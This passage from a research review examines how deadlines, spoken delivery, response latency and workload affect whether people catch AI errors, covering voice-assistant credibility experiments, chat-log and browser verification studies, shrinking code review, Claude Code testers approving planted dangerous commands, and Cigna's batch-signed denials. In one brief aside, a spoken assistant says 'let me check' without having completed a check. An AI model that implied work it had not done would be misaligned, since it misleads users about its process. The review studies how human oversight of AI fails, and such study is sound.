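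*Algorithm Reliance* found something similar in a laboratory experiment on service work, where pressure rises as customers arrive faster. Participants were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when they were busier and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made higher-quality recommendations and those with the worse one did slightly worse.

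This argument for following the AI holds only if people have a realistic estimate of its accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues' first group had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right on 58% of the cases they judged. A hurried person may also know the AI's average accuracy but not its accuracy on the kind of case in front of them.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a hurried nurse 60%. In one case out of ten, the patient has an allergy that the AI doesn't know about, and the AI is right in only 20% of these cases. If the nurse follows the AI except in these cases, where she is still right 60% of the time, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. She needs only enough time to notice the allergy, which may be a few seconds with the chart open.

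If a wrong dose could kill the patient while a short delay would do little harm, the nurse should question whether she needs to decide now. If the hospital requires her approval as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, her approval provides no protection if she approves everything, even if that is sensible with only ten seconds per patient. The hospital would need to give her more time or fewer cases, or admit that the AI is making the decisions.

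### Time without the means to judge

Extra time does little for people who lack the relevant knowledge or evidence. Rastogi and colleagues expected it to help only when people knew enough to make a different prediction. The results fit that expectation. With more time, people caught more of the reversed predictions but no more of the others.

As the font experiments showed, more time may not be enough even when people have all the information they need. In Shaw and Nave's study, which used similar puzzles, people with no deadline still accepted three quarters of the wrong answers. Similarly, in research on reasoning without AI, rushing people clearly makes them less accurate, but encouraging them to think slowly helps only slightly, if at all, and a brief enforced delay can fail to make them more reflective.

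The time people choose to spend is also hard to interpret. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation. Those who took longer after seeing the advice were more likely to change their minds and changed them by more, while the time they had spent forming their initial belief didn't predict either. So people who considered the advice longer tended to be more influenced by it. The extra time may not have caused the change, since people who decide to change their answer need time to move the slider.

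Extra time might just make people more hesitant if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the assistant is usually right, they will then reject more right answers than wrong ones, like user C in the example of a hundred answers. A tenant with an hour to think about an AI's claim that she must give two months' notice may be in this position. If she doesn't have the lease, she would use the hour best by asking the landlord for a copy, since she may need only two minutes to find the clause once she has it.

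## Are instant spoken answers checked less than written ones?

There is fairly good evidence that people notice fewer errors in answers they hear than in answers they read. A tenant who reads an AI's claim that she must give two months' notice can reread it, and she may find a link to the law behind it. If she hears it from a smart speaker while cooking, she can do neither, and she may start to doubt it only after the speech has moved on. Very few experiments have tested whether people notice even fewer errors when the spoken answer is instant.

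Spoken answers differ from written ones in several ways. Listeners have to keep up with the speaker and remember the words, as a University of Delaware article on reading and listening explains. They also often don't learn where the information came from. *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) cites a 2021 audit that found most responses from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had no identifiable source. A voice also seems human, even when a computer produces it. Many people use voice assistants because their hands and eyes are busy, so they have less attention for judging the answer. People in conversation usually reply within a fifth of a second, so a pause that would go unnoticed in a text chat can feel awkward in speech.

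### The same words, read or heard

Gaiser and Utz tested 399 people in Germany and then repeated the experiment with 398 others. Each participant received six answers from an invented service called Yoursearch. Half the participants read them as search-engine snippets, and the other half heard Alexa's voice read the same text. Three of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how well the words "authentic," "believable" and "accurate" described each answer.

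Listeners' ratings were about 0.2 points higher than readers' in both experiments (*d* = 0.26 and 0.25), which is a small effect. A randomly chosen listener would have given a higher average rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time.

The table breaks this down by accuracy, using the averages implied by the researchers' statistical models.

| Answers | Read | Heard | Difference |
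|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, accurate | 5.73 | 5.85 | +0.12 |
| Experiment 1, inaccurate | 5.16 | 5.49 | +0.33 |
| Experiment 2, accurate | 5.75 | 5.86 | +0.11 |
| Experiment 2, inaccurate | 5.25 | 5.55 | +0.30 |

Most of the credibility that speech added went to inaccurate answers, while the differences for accurate answers were small enough to be due to chance. Listeners were therefore worse than readers at telling good answers from bad. Readers also did poorly, rating the inaccurate answers above 5 out of 7.

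The results for missing sources are less clear. Each answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. In the first experiment, readers rated unsourced answers (5.37) below those from reputable sources (5.65), while listeners rated the two about the same (5.79 and 5.80). In the second experiment, readers no longer marked down unsourced answers, so the difference between reading and listening mostly disappeared. Gaiser and Utz report that the remaining difference wasn't significant (*p* = .17), although it appears significant in the paper's detailed model output.

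In both experiments, however, listeners rated an answer lower when it named a weak source, but not when it named no source. This gives the makers of voice assistants a bad incentive to leave weak sources unnamed.

More broadly, Gaiser's dissertation found that people like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers, according to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an announcement by IWM, the German research institute where she did the work.

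These experiments don't show that speed caused the effect. Gaiser and Utz didn't vary response latency, and participants received ready-made recordings, so nobody asked a question or waited for a reply. Gaiser and Utz also measured belief, not whether anyone looked anything up. In addition, the two groups thought they were judging different products. People may have learned to doubt search results more than smart speakers, in which case part of the effect would come from their distrust of search engines.

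Participants also had nothing to do but listen. Someone driving or cooking would presumably catch even fewer errors, so the laboratory result may understate how many errors listeners miss in everyday use.

### Why errors are harder to hear

Utz gives two reasons why people question speech less than text. The first is that people in conversation normally assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. The second is that speech is harder to process, and inconsistencies are easier to find in text because people can reread it. The first reason implies that people would also question chatbots less, since chatbots hold a conversation, while the second implies that they would not, since the text stays on the screen.

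Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tested this in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants got the same content as a page that looked like Wikipedia, a video of ChatGPT typing, or a video of Alexa speaking. Half of the answers contained errors, including contradictions that a person could spot without knowing the subject. One answer advised making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

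In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones with Alexa than with the encyclopedia page. With ChatGPT, people in the first experiment did significantly better than with Alexa and about as well as with the encyclopedia. In the second, they did significantly worse than with the encyclopedia and about as badly as with Alexa. Removing the brand names made no difference.

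Anderl and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that listening and conversation both make errors harder to catch. But the experiment also changed the delivery rate. Alexa's and ChatGPT's answers unfolded gradually in a video, while the encyclopedia page appeared all at once. Part of the apparent effect of conversation could come from receiving the answer at a pace set by the machine.

Processing fluency doesn't seem to explain why speech is convincing. An earlier section described evidence that people take ease of processing as a sign of truth, but Anderl and colleagues' participants found the spoken answers harder to process. In the first experiment, they rated Alexa's answers 5.61 out of 7 for ease, compared with 5.95 for ChatGPT's and 5.97 for the encyclopedia's. If ease were all that mattered, Alexa should have been the least believable of the three. People who found the information easier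 to process did tend to believe it more, so the effort of listening probably lowered Alexa's credibility and something else more than made up for it.

A sense of dealing with an intelligent being may make answers seem more credible. People reported a stronger sense of this with Alexa (3.41) and ChatGPT (3.72) than with the encyclopedia (2.49), and those who felt it more also found the answers more credible. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary the feeling separately from the format.

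When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy each kind of source was, participants ranked online encyclopedias first. Yet they rated the same information as more credible when an assistant presented it, so asking only about general trust would not have revealed this effect.

These four experiments are not fully independent, because Utz worked on all of them and Anderl and colleagues reused some of the topics. The best outside support comes from *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 Americans. Participants asked a simulated AI system 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone waited two seconds and then saw the answer on the screen, and about half also heard a synthetic voice read it out.

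The people who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They could reread the text as often as they liked, so the voice itself must have contributed to the higher ratings. It raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by only about 20%, and by about half that for questions about medication. It didn't change how trustworthy participants rated the system overall.

The evidence for that effect is probably weaker than the published figures imply. Its standard error, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is, was 0.004. For two other ratings by the same people it was 0.03 and 0.04, which suggests a calculation error. With a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04, the effect of the voice would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

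### Thinking while listening

Listening may also change how people reason. Geipel and Keysar's *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought* describes five experiments from 2023 in which 1,243 people either heard or read the same problems, none of which involved AI. Listeners gave more intuitive and less analytic answers than readers did.

According to a summary in *To Write or Not to Write*, the tasks included judging whether arguments were logically valid and noticing distorted details in a question. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Listeners were also more likely to give the tempting wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat and ball problem.

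This result is relevant to AI because a distorted question closely resembles a fluent answer with one wrong detail. Its cause is less clear. Geipel and Keysar propose that people think more intuitively when they hear a problem than when they read it. A simpler possibility is that listeners have to remember the prices of the bat and the ball while working out the answer, which leaves them less mental capacity for reasoning. The distinction matters for design because a transcript would help with a memory problem but might do little about a habit of taking speech at face value.

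### Evidence against a voice advantage

Some studies have found no advantage for speech, or even the opposite. Gaiser and Utz mention an experiment by Ischen and colleagues in which people did more cognitive processing with a voice assistant than with a text-based one. The extra processing might help listeners catch errors, or it might go into following the words and leave less for judging them. Anderl and colleagues asked people how much mental effort they had put in and found no significant difference between the formats. That doesn't settle the question, because people may not know what they spent their effort on.

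Gaiser and Utz also describe a 2021 study of messaging apps in which people found text and audio equally believable, and video more believable than either. This suggests that sound alone doesn't always make a message more convincing. It isn't a direct contradiction, because a person sending a voice message is different from an assistant answering a question.

In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 people asked GPT-4 health questions through a chat page, an Amazon Echo speaker and a small homemade robot. They trusted information from the chat page more than information from the robot. According to the abstract, trust was highest for text, but the difference between text and the speaker was tiny and far from significant (*p* = .63). With so few people, the experiment couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one Gaiser and Utz found.

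The interviews are more useful. Participants said they trusted text partly because they could reread it and compare its parts, and one said they could do "a million other things" while listening. Being able to check an answer can therefore be a reason to trust it. This would fit the other experiments if rereading raises people's confidence in accurate answers and lowers it in inaccurate ones.

### Do listeners look things up less?

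There is much less evidence on whether people check spoken answers less than on whether they believe them more. *Believing Anthropomorphism* asked participants after each answer whether they would validate it with other sources. The voice raised their accuracy ratings but made no detectable difference to whether they said they would check. Participants were more inclined to check answers about health and medication, whether or not they had heard them aloud. These were only stated intentions, though, and people can easily say they would check an answer without doing so.

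Anderl and colleagues have a little data on whether people checked facts. At the end of the first experiment, 44 of 600 participants admitted that they had looked up facts online during the study. The share didn't differ significantly between the formats, but with only about 15 such people per format, even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. As planned, the researchers excluded these 44 from the main analysis because they wanted to study unaided judgment, so the main results cover only people who didn't report looking anything up.

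So listeners seem mainly to lose the ability to notice errors while taking in the answer. This could still lead them to check sources less, because someone who notices nothing wrong has little reason to open one. Neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether that happens.

### Spoken answers after 0.4 or 6 seconds

*Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, a master's thesis by Lavnikevich (2026), is the most direct test of speed. Lavnikevich gave 36 people written answers and 34 other people the same answers in a synthetic voice. In the voice version, participants read each question aloud before the simulated assistant replied. Answers began either 0.4 or 6 seconds after the question. Half of the 100 answers were wrong, and participants knew this in advance. They had 13 seconds to judge each written answer and 7 seconds to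 judge each spoken one.

Lavnikevich expected people to find quick answers more believable for simple questions and slow answers more believable for complex ones. The table shows how often people believed the answers.

| Question | Text, 0.4 s | Text, 6 s | Voice, 0.4 s | Voice, 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 62.5% | 60.1% | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| Complex | 66.9% | 69.4% | 71.7% | 68.7% |

The text results followed the prediction, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .17). With the voice, people believed quick answers slightly more for both kinds of question, but neither that difference (*p* = .21) nor the predicted interaction between speed and complexity (*p* = .57) was significant.

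Lavnikevich acknowledges that the samples may have been too small to detect a real effect. The published statistics allow an estimate of how large that effect could be. On average, people believed the instant spoken answers 2.3 percentage points more often than the delayed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point less often to about 6 points more often. The predicted pattern in the text study is even less certain. The effect of delay was 4.9 points more favorable for complex questions than for simple ones, with an interval from about −2 to +12.

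The two studies don't establish that speed matters more in speech than in text. Instant answers had a 2.3-point advantage in the speech study and none in the text study, but the studies used separate groups of people, and the difference between the two effects is about as large as its standard error. Lavnikevich suggests that a six-second silence feels like an interruption in spoken conversation, which may be true, but these data can't establish it.

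The effect may be larger for some answers and some listeners. Lavnikevich sorted the answers by how many people believed them. Among complex answers in the least-believed third, listeners believed 52.5% of those that came at once and 42.9% of those that came after six seconds. This would be worrying, because people have the most reason to doubt these answers. However, the comparison involves only 14 answers, which Lavnikevich grouped after the experiment, and simple answers in the same third showed a small difference in the opposite direction. The more confident half of listeners also believed instant answers more often, as did the slower half, but anyone who checks enough subgroups will usually find a few such differences by chance.

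The thesis gives better evidence on how well people judged the answers. Listeners believed 74.5% of the right answers and 61.8% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Readers believed 72.6% of the right answers and 56.6% of the wrong ones, a gap of 16 points. Both groups were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The delay hardly changed how often people judged an answer correctly in either format.

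Overall, people believed 64.7% of the written answers and 68.2% of the spoken ones, even after a general warning that half were false. They had no stake in the outcome and often felt rushed, so this doesn't show how they would treat an answer they needed.

In 17.5% of cases, listeners also judged the answer before the recording had finished. They may have recognized the answer at once or lost patience.

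### Awkward silences and "let me see"

If silence is what makes a slow spoken reply a problem, a few filler words might help. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025), people talked with nine characters in a virtual store, hotel and museum. A language model generated their replies, which began after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, the character stood silently, showed a loading icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see."

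Longer delays made the characters seem slower and left a worse overall impression, especially beyond 4 seconds. The thinking gestures and filler phrases made the characters seem quicker to respond, most clearly at long delays. The loading icon made no significant difference. The wording of a filler may matter. Maslych and colleagues review earlier research which found that a bare "uh" could make a robot seem less intelligent and less likable, while fuller phrases could cover a delay without doing so.

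These results are about comfort. Maslych and colleagues didn't plant errors or ask participants whether particular statements were true. Their closest question was whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive," which combines three different things, so a participant might have disagreed simply because the character was slow. The study gives designers a good reason to avoid long silences, but it doesn't show whether people catch more mistakes when they have to wait.

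Fillers could either increase or reduce scrutiny. They might make a wait tolerable, giving listeners time to work out their own answer, as people did with Park and colleagues' slow algorithm. But they might also occupy listeners' attention during the wait, and "let me see" suggests that the system is considering the question carefully, whether or not it is. As the freight calls showed, the sentence after "let me check" isn't always based on a completed check.

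Fillers could also help show why an instant spoken answer might be more convincing. If it convinces people because the conversation feels smooth, a filler should have much the same effect as a fast answer. A filler should have less effect if instant answers convince people by leaving them no time to think.

### How fast the voice talks

Even if a spoken answer starts after a delay, it can be spoken too quickly for people to judge what it says. In 1976, Norman Miller and colleagues reported that people found a faster speaker more credible and agreed more with the message. One explanation is that fast talkers sound knowledgeable. Another is that they leave listeners no time to think of objections.

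Stephen Smith and David Shaffer tested these explanations in 1991 by playing students messages that they either agreed or disagreed with. Fast speech made messages more persuasive to students who disagreed with them and less persuasive to students who agreed. If it had only made the speaker sound knowledgeable, it should have helped both kinds of message. Fast speech apparently kept students who disagreed from thinking of objections, and students who agreed from thinking of supporting arguments. Smith and Shaffer's later work suggested that both explanations can be right, depending on how much the listener cares about the topic.

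The pace of a spoken AI answer might affect how closely people check it. If a voice makes one factual claim every 12 words, the listener has 4.8 seconds for each claim at 150 words a minute and 3.6 seconds at 200. A reader can stop to think about a claim that seems odd, but a listener has to think about it while the next one is arriving.

Lavnikevich's listeners were no better than readers at judging complex answers, even though they took an average of 14.5 seconds, counting from when the voice began, and readers took a little over 9. Listeners have to follow the pace of the voice, so they can't spend most of their time on one doubtful phrase as readers can.

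The older experiments used human speakers and mostly concerned opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about synthetic voices and facts. None of the assistant experiments described above varied the speaking rate, and Lavnikevich used the speech software's default. The effect of speaking rate would be easy to test. If the counterarguing explanation is right, faster speech should make listeners worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept both.

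### Telling speech and speed apart

People are modestly worse at scrutinizing spoken answers than written ones, but nobody has shown that they consult other sources less often. It is unknown whether speaking the answer instantly makes a difference. The only experiment covered here that varied the delay and measured belief in spoken answers is compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter.

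An experiment that separated the two would have to vary format and delay independently. Everyone would put the same questions to the same assistant and get the same words back. Some answers would contain planted errors that people could catch by thinking carefully or by opening a source. Participants would get the answers in one of these formats:

| Format | Can people reread it? | Who sets the pace? | Is there a voice? |
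|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Yes | Reader | No |
| Text that appears at speaking speed and then vanishes | No | System | No |
| Speech | No | System | Yes |
| Speech with a transcript | Yes | Mixed | Yes |

In each format, half of the answers would begin after half a second and half after four seconds. Comparing speech with vanishing text would show the effect of the voice itself, and comparing speech with and without a transcript would show how much a transcript helps people catch errors. Instant speech would be a separate danger only if removing the delay reduced error detection more for speech than for ordinary text.

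The time for judging each answer should start when the answer ends, so that a longer delay doesn't also shorten decision time. Participants should earn money for correct judgments and lose a little time whenever they open a source, as they would in real life. The researchers could then measure verification directly, along with how many right and wrong answers participants accept. Some participants could hear a filler during the four-second wait, to test whether the wait has the same effect when it feels less awkward. Others could do a second task while listening, since many people use voice assistants while busy.

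The experiment would need to be much larger than Lavnikevich's. Based on the variation in that voice study, it would need about 190 people per format, each judging 100 answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between formats in the effect of delay. Analyzing the wrong answers separately could take up to twice as many people, because only half of the judgments would count.

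## How much do people check AI output in everyday use and at work?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers asked people to judge an answer. In everyday use nobody asks them to, and they can move on without checking. Chat records, browser logs and surveys give some idea of how often they check. At work, checking is often someone's job, but AI can produce more than that person has time to review. None of the studies below measured whether people check a faster AI less, so they are mainly evidence about how much people check and what else affects it.

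### Doubts that show up in chat records

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from 98,007 conversations in two collections, ShareChat and WildChat. The ShareChat conversations were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and users had shared them publicly. The WildChat conversations were with ChatGPT, and users had agreed to share them with researchers.

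A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs of answers and user messages, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user's message engaged with it. In 28.7% of these pairs, the user asked for support, as in "Are you sure?", or disputed the answer. The share was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

These figures are approximate. A human coder who reviewed a sample agreed with about 90% of the labels for checking and disputing, but only 81% of the labels for accepting. If all the mistaken "accepting" labels were missed checks or disputes, the true share would be around 40%.

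How often users questioned answers also varied widely between conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. About 14% of the technical-help conversations reached this level, compared with 5% of the writing ones. This may be because programmers learn right away that something is wrong when their code crashes, while writers have less to object to in a slightly dull paragraph.

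The measure misses any checking outside the conversation. Someone who looks up the answer, finds it was right and asks the next question counts as accepting it, and so does someone who doubts the answer but doesn't say so. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that got no reply, which presumably include the last answer in most conversations. Users may leave because they are satisfied, have given up on the AI or have gone to check elsewhere. If every conversation ended with one unanswered message, and these messages qualified for the analysis as often as the rest, counting them as unquestioned would lower the share from 28.7% to about 24%.

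Biswas and Lin didn't know which answers were right, so some users may have disputed correct ones. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is also relying on the system that made the claim to check it. About 32% of the recorded answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address that users could check instead, although some users may have seen links that the records didn't preserve.

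Biswas and Lin didn't analyze response latency. Their closest measure was whether the record included the model's intermediate reasoning, since answers with reasoning usually take longer. In ShareChat, the odds that a user would dispute an answer rather than accept it were 50% higher when the record included reasoning. In WildChat, they were 14% lower. The two collections involve different models and users, so neither result should be read as an effect of waiting.

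### Who opens another tab?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people install a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened, so that checking outside the chat could be observed. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The page already showed a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. A button below the chatbot opened a web search.

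Eighty-two participants opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for each of the six questions, 54 did so for only some of the questions, and 63 never did. On any one question, about 55% of participants opened such a page, and a chat transcript would not have recorded these visits.

Participants looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but whether the chatbot was actually right made no detectable difference. In written comments, 115 participants said they decided case by case, for instance by whether an answer sounded wrong, but only 54 actually varied their browsing.

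People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants had before the study, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had just caught the chatbot making three mistakes might well report less trust, in which case checking would have lowered trust, rather than low trust leading to more checking.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. On the biodiversity question, for example, the chatbot answered Venezuela, and some web pages give the same answer, but the correct answer was Colombia. Checking web pages would probably help more with a question on which sources agree, such as a train time. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, but a given person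 did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The advantage may therefore come from differences between people rather than from using the tools.

The experiment probably overstates how much people check AI output in ordinary life. The search button was a reminder to check, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey quit rather than install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

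### Checking as a routine

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) casts doubt on the assumption that people check an AI because they distrust it. In its survey of 153 people, two thirds of whom used chatbots every day, about 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and only 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. But people who trusted chatbots more reported checking just as often. The correlation between trust and checking was .01 (95% CI −.15 to .17).

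Pyae's explanation is that frequent users check AI output out of habit, much as people proofread their own writing without distrusting themselves. If so, fast answers could raise trust without reducing checking. Checking could also fall while trust stays the same, for example if fast answers leave people no natural pause in which to check.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and most respondents were students. After Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation between trust and checking became −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04, so trusting users may check somewhat less. The survey also relies on self-reports, and Yazan and colleagues' participants didn't describe their checking very accurately.

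The browser records give some support to the idea that checking is routine, since 145 of the 199 participants either consulted ordinary web pages for every question or never did. If checking is largely a habit, the speed of an answer might mostly affect the other 54, but that is only a guess because Yazan and colleagues didn't vary the chatbot's speed.

### When output outgrows review

At work, how carefully people check AI output may depend on how much of it arrives each day rather than how soon each answer begins. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day and a proper review takes 10 minutes, so she can review 48 items. If AI raises output to 120 items a day, she can either spend 4 minutes on each or review 48 properly and leave 72 waiting. If she keeps reviewing properly, after five days she would have a backlog of 360 items, which would take seven and a half days to clear.

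Whether a reviewer catches more mistakes by checking some items thoroughly or all of them quickly depends on how long mistakes take to find. Suppose she has eight hours to review 120 items, one in ten has a defect, and a ten-minute review finds 80% of defects. If she spends ten minutes on each of 48 randomly chosen items, she finds about 3.8 of the 12 defects. Spending four minutes on every item finds the same number if the shorter review catches 32% of defects. She finds more if most defects are obvious at a glance, and fewer if she needs most of the ten minutes just to understand the item. Ten-minute reviews of the riskiest 48 items would find more defects than reviews of a random 48, provided she can tell which items are riskiest.

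If her company releases the 72 items without review instead of letting them wait, about 8 defects a day will get through, up from about 1, even though the AI's work is no worse than what people produced. Deadlines in the laboratory sometimes made people accept more of an AI's mistakes, and here a backlog has the same effect without a deadline.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

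| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Share with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Roughly 39 of the original 100 had a human comment, compared with roughly 65 of the later 310. The number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99.

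The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is decent evidence that the lighter review didn't let through a large number of obvious failures.

It is much weaker evidence that the reviews were still good. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. Developers can also fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

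The revert rate depends on the whole process, including how well developers and AI tools write code and what the automated reviewers catch. If the automated reviewers found the defects that hurried humans missed, the rate would stay flat while human review got worse. It would also stay flat if human review had never caught many serious defects, in which case the company lost less than the table suggests.

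Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look smaller, because reverts undo changes from earlier, when there were fewer of them, but are divided by the current, larger total. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. To measure review quality directly, the company would need to plant known defects in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers find.

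Pull requests labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes of similar size. They got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The drop in review therefore seems to have affected code in general, not just code labeled as AI-written.

Other organizations show a similar decline in the depth of code review, but not in the share of changes reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Humans continued to review about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Some of this drop may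 be because changes contain more routine code that needs no comment. However, developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, which they blame on both productivity pressure and the volume of AI-assisted work.

He and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of AI's speed from that of the company's target. Output barely changed when the order came and rose as individual developers started using AI, so the tools probably account for most of the extra volume. But the target counted merged changes, not careful reviews, which gave reviewers a reason to approve quickly when the queue grew. He and colleagues recommend that companies with output targets also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

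### Approving an agent's next command

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, though it may ask the user's permission before running a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check the commands, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them if 97% were safe.

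Anthropic tested error detection with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, an overreliance rate of about 86%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

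Users may check commands more carefully than these results suggest. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which gives it an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Testers who had already seen 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue, such as how fast they clicked.

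People learn to click "yes" when an agent interrupts them dozens of times, almost always for something harmless, and each request holds up the work until they approve it. This has more to do with repetition and incentives than with the agent's speed. Users of the same product are much more likely to push back when it presents a plan for approval, and they reject 39% of plans. Plans presumably come up less often and give users more to have an opinion about. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

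### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 payment requests they denied over two months.

According to former employees, a computer compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a doctor, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials. So the 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, and a doctor may not have looked at a particular claim.

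The system in this case, known as PxDx, appears to have been a fixed list of rules that Cigna adopted more than a decade earlier. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it learned from data, and Cigna (2025) has denied in court that it is even an "algorithm". People often cite the case in discussions of AI, and it is still relevant because it shows what can happen to human approval when a machine makes the first decision.

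If the reporting is right, incentives explain the speed of the reviews. Processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without review, until its PxDx system made denials cheap. Doctors got a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. When it considered adding one nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. Even ten minutes per claim would have made little difference if doctors didn't open the file, and Cigna had designed the process so that they didn't need to. Many states require a doctor to review medical denials, which helps explain why a person signed them at all.

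Cigna told ProPublica that this reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

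Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge let the case continue in March 2025 but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, which the patients were allowed to revise. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three of the six patients because, according to Cigna, PxDx hadn't evaluated their cases. In an August 2026 *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two remaining patients and Cigna asked for more time. The court had not yet decided whether the patients could represent a wider class, or whether Cigna's doctors had properly reviewed the claims they denied.

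## Which ways of slowing an interaction improve checking, and at what cost?

Claude Code's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though each request stopped the work until they answered it. Interrupting people is evidently not enough to make them check, and what they have to do during the interruption may matter more.

Suppose a nurse asks an AI for a drug dose. The hospital could make her wait 30 seconds for the answer, enter her own dose first, or click a button to see the AI's suggestion. It could also show her the relevant line of the drug's label, ask her whether the patient has kidney disease, or make her confirm the dose and the patient's name before the pump starts. Each might take her 30 seconds, but only some give her anything to check the answer against.

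### Wait, answer first, or ask for the advice

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested it with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

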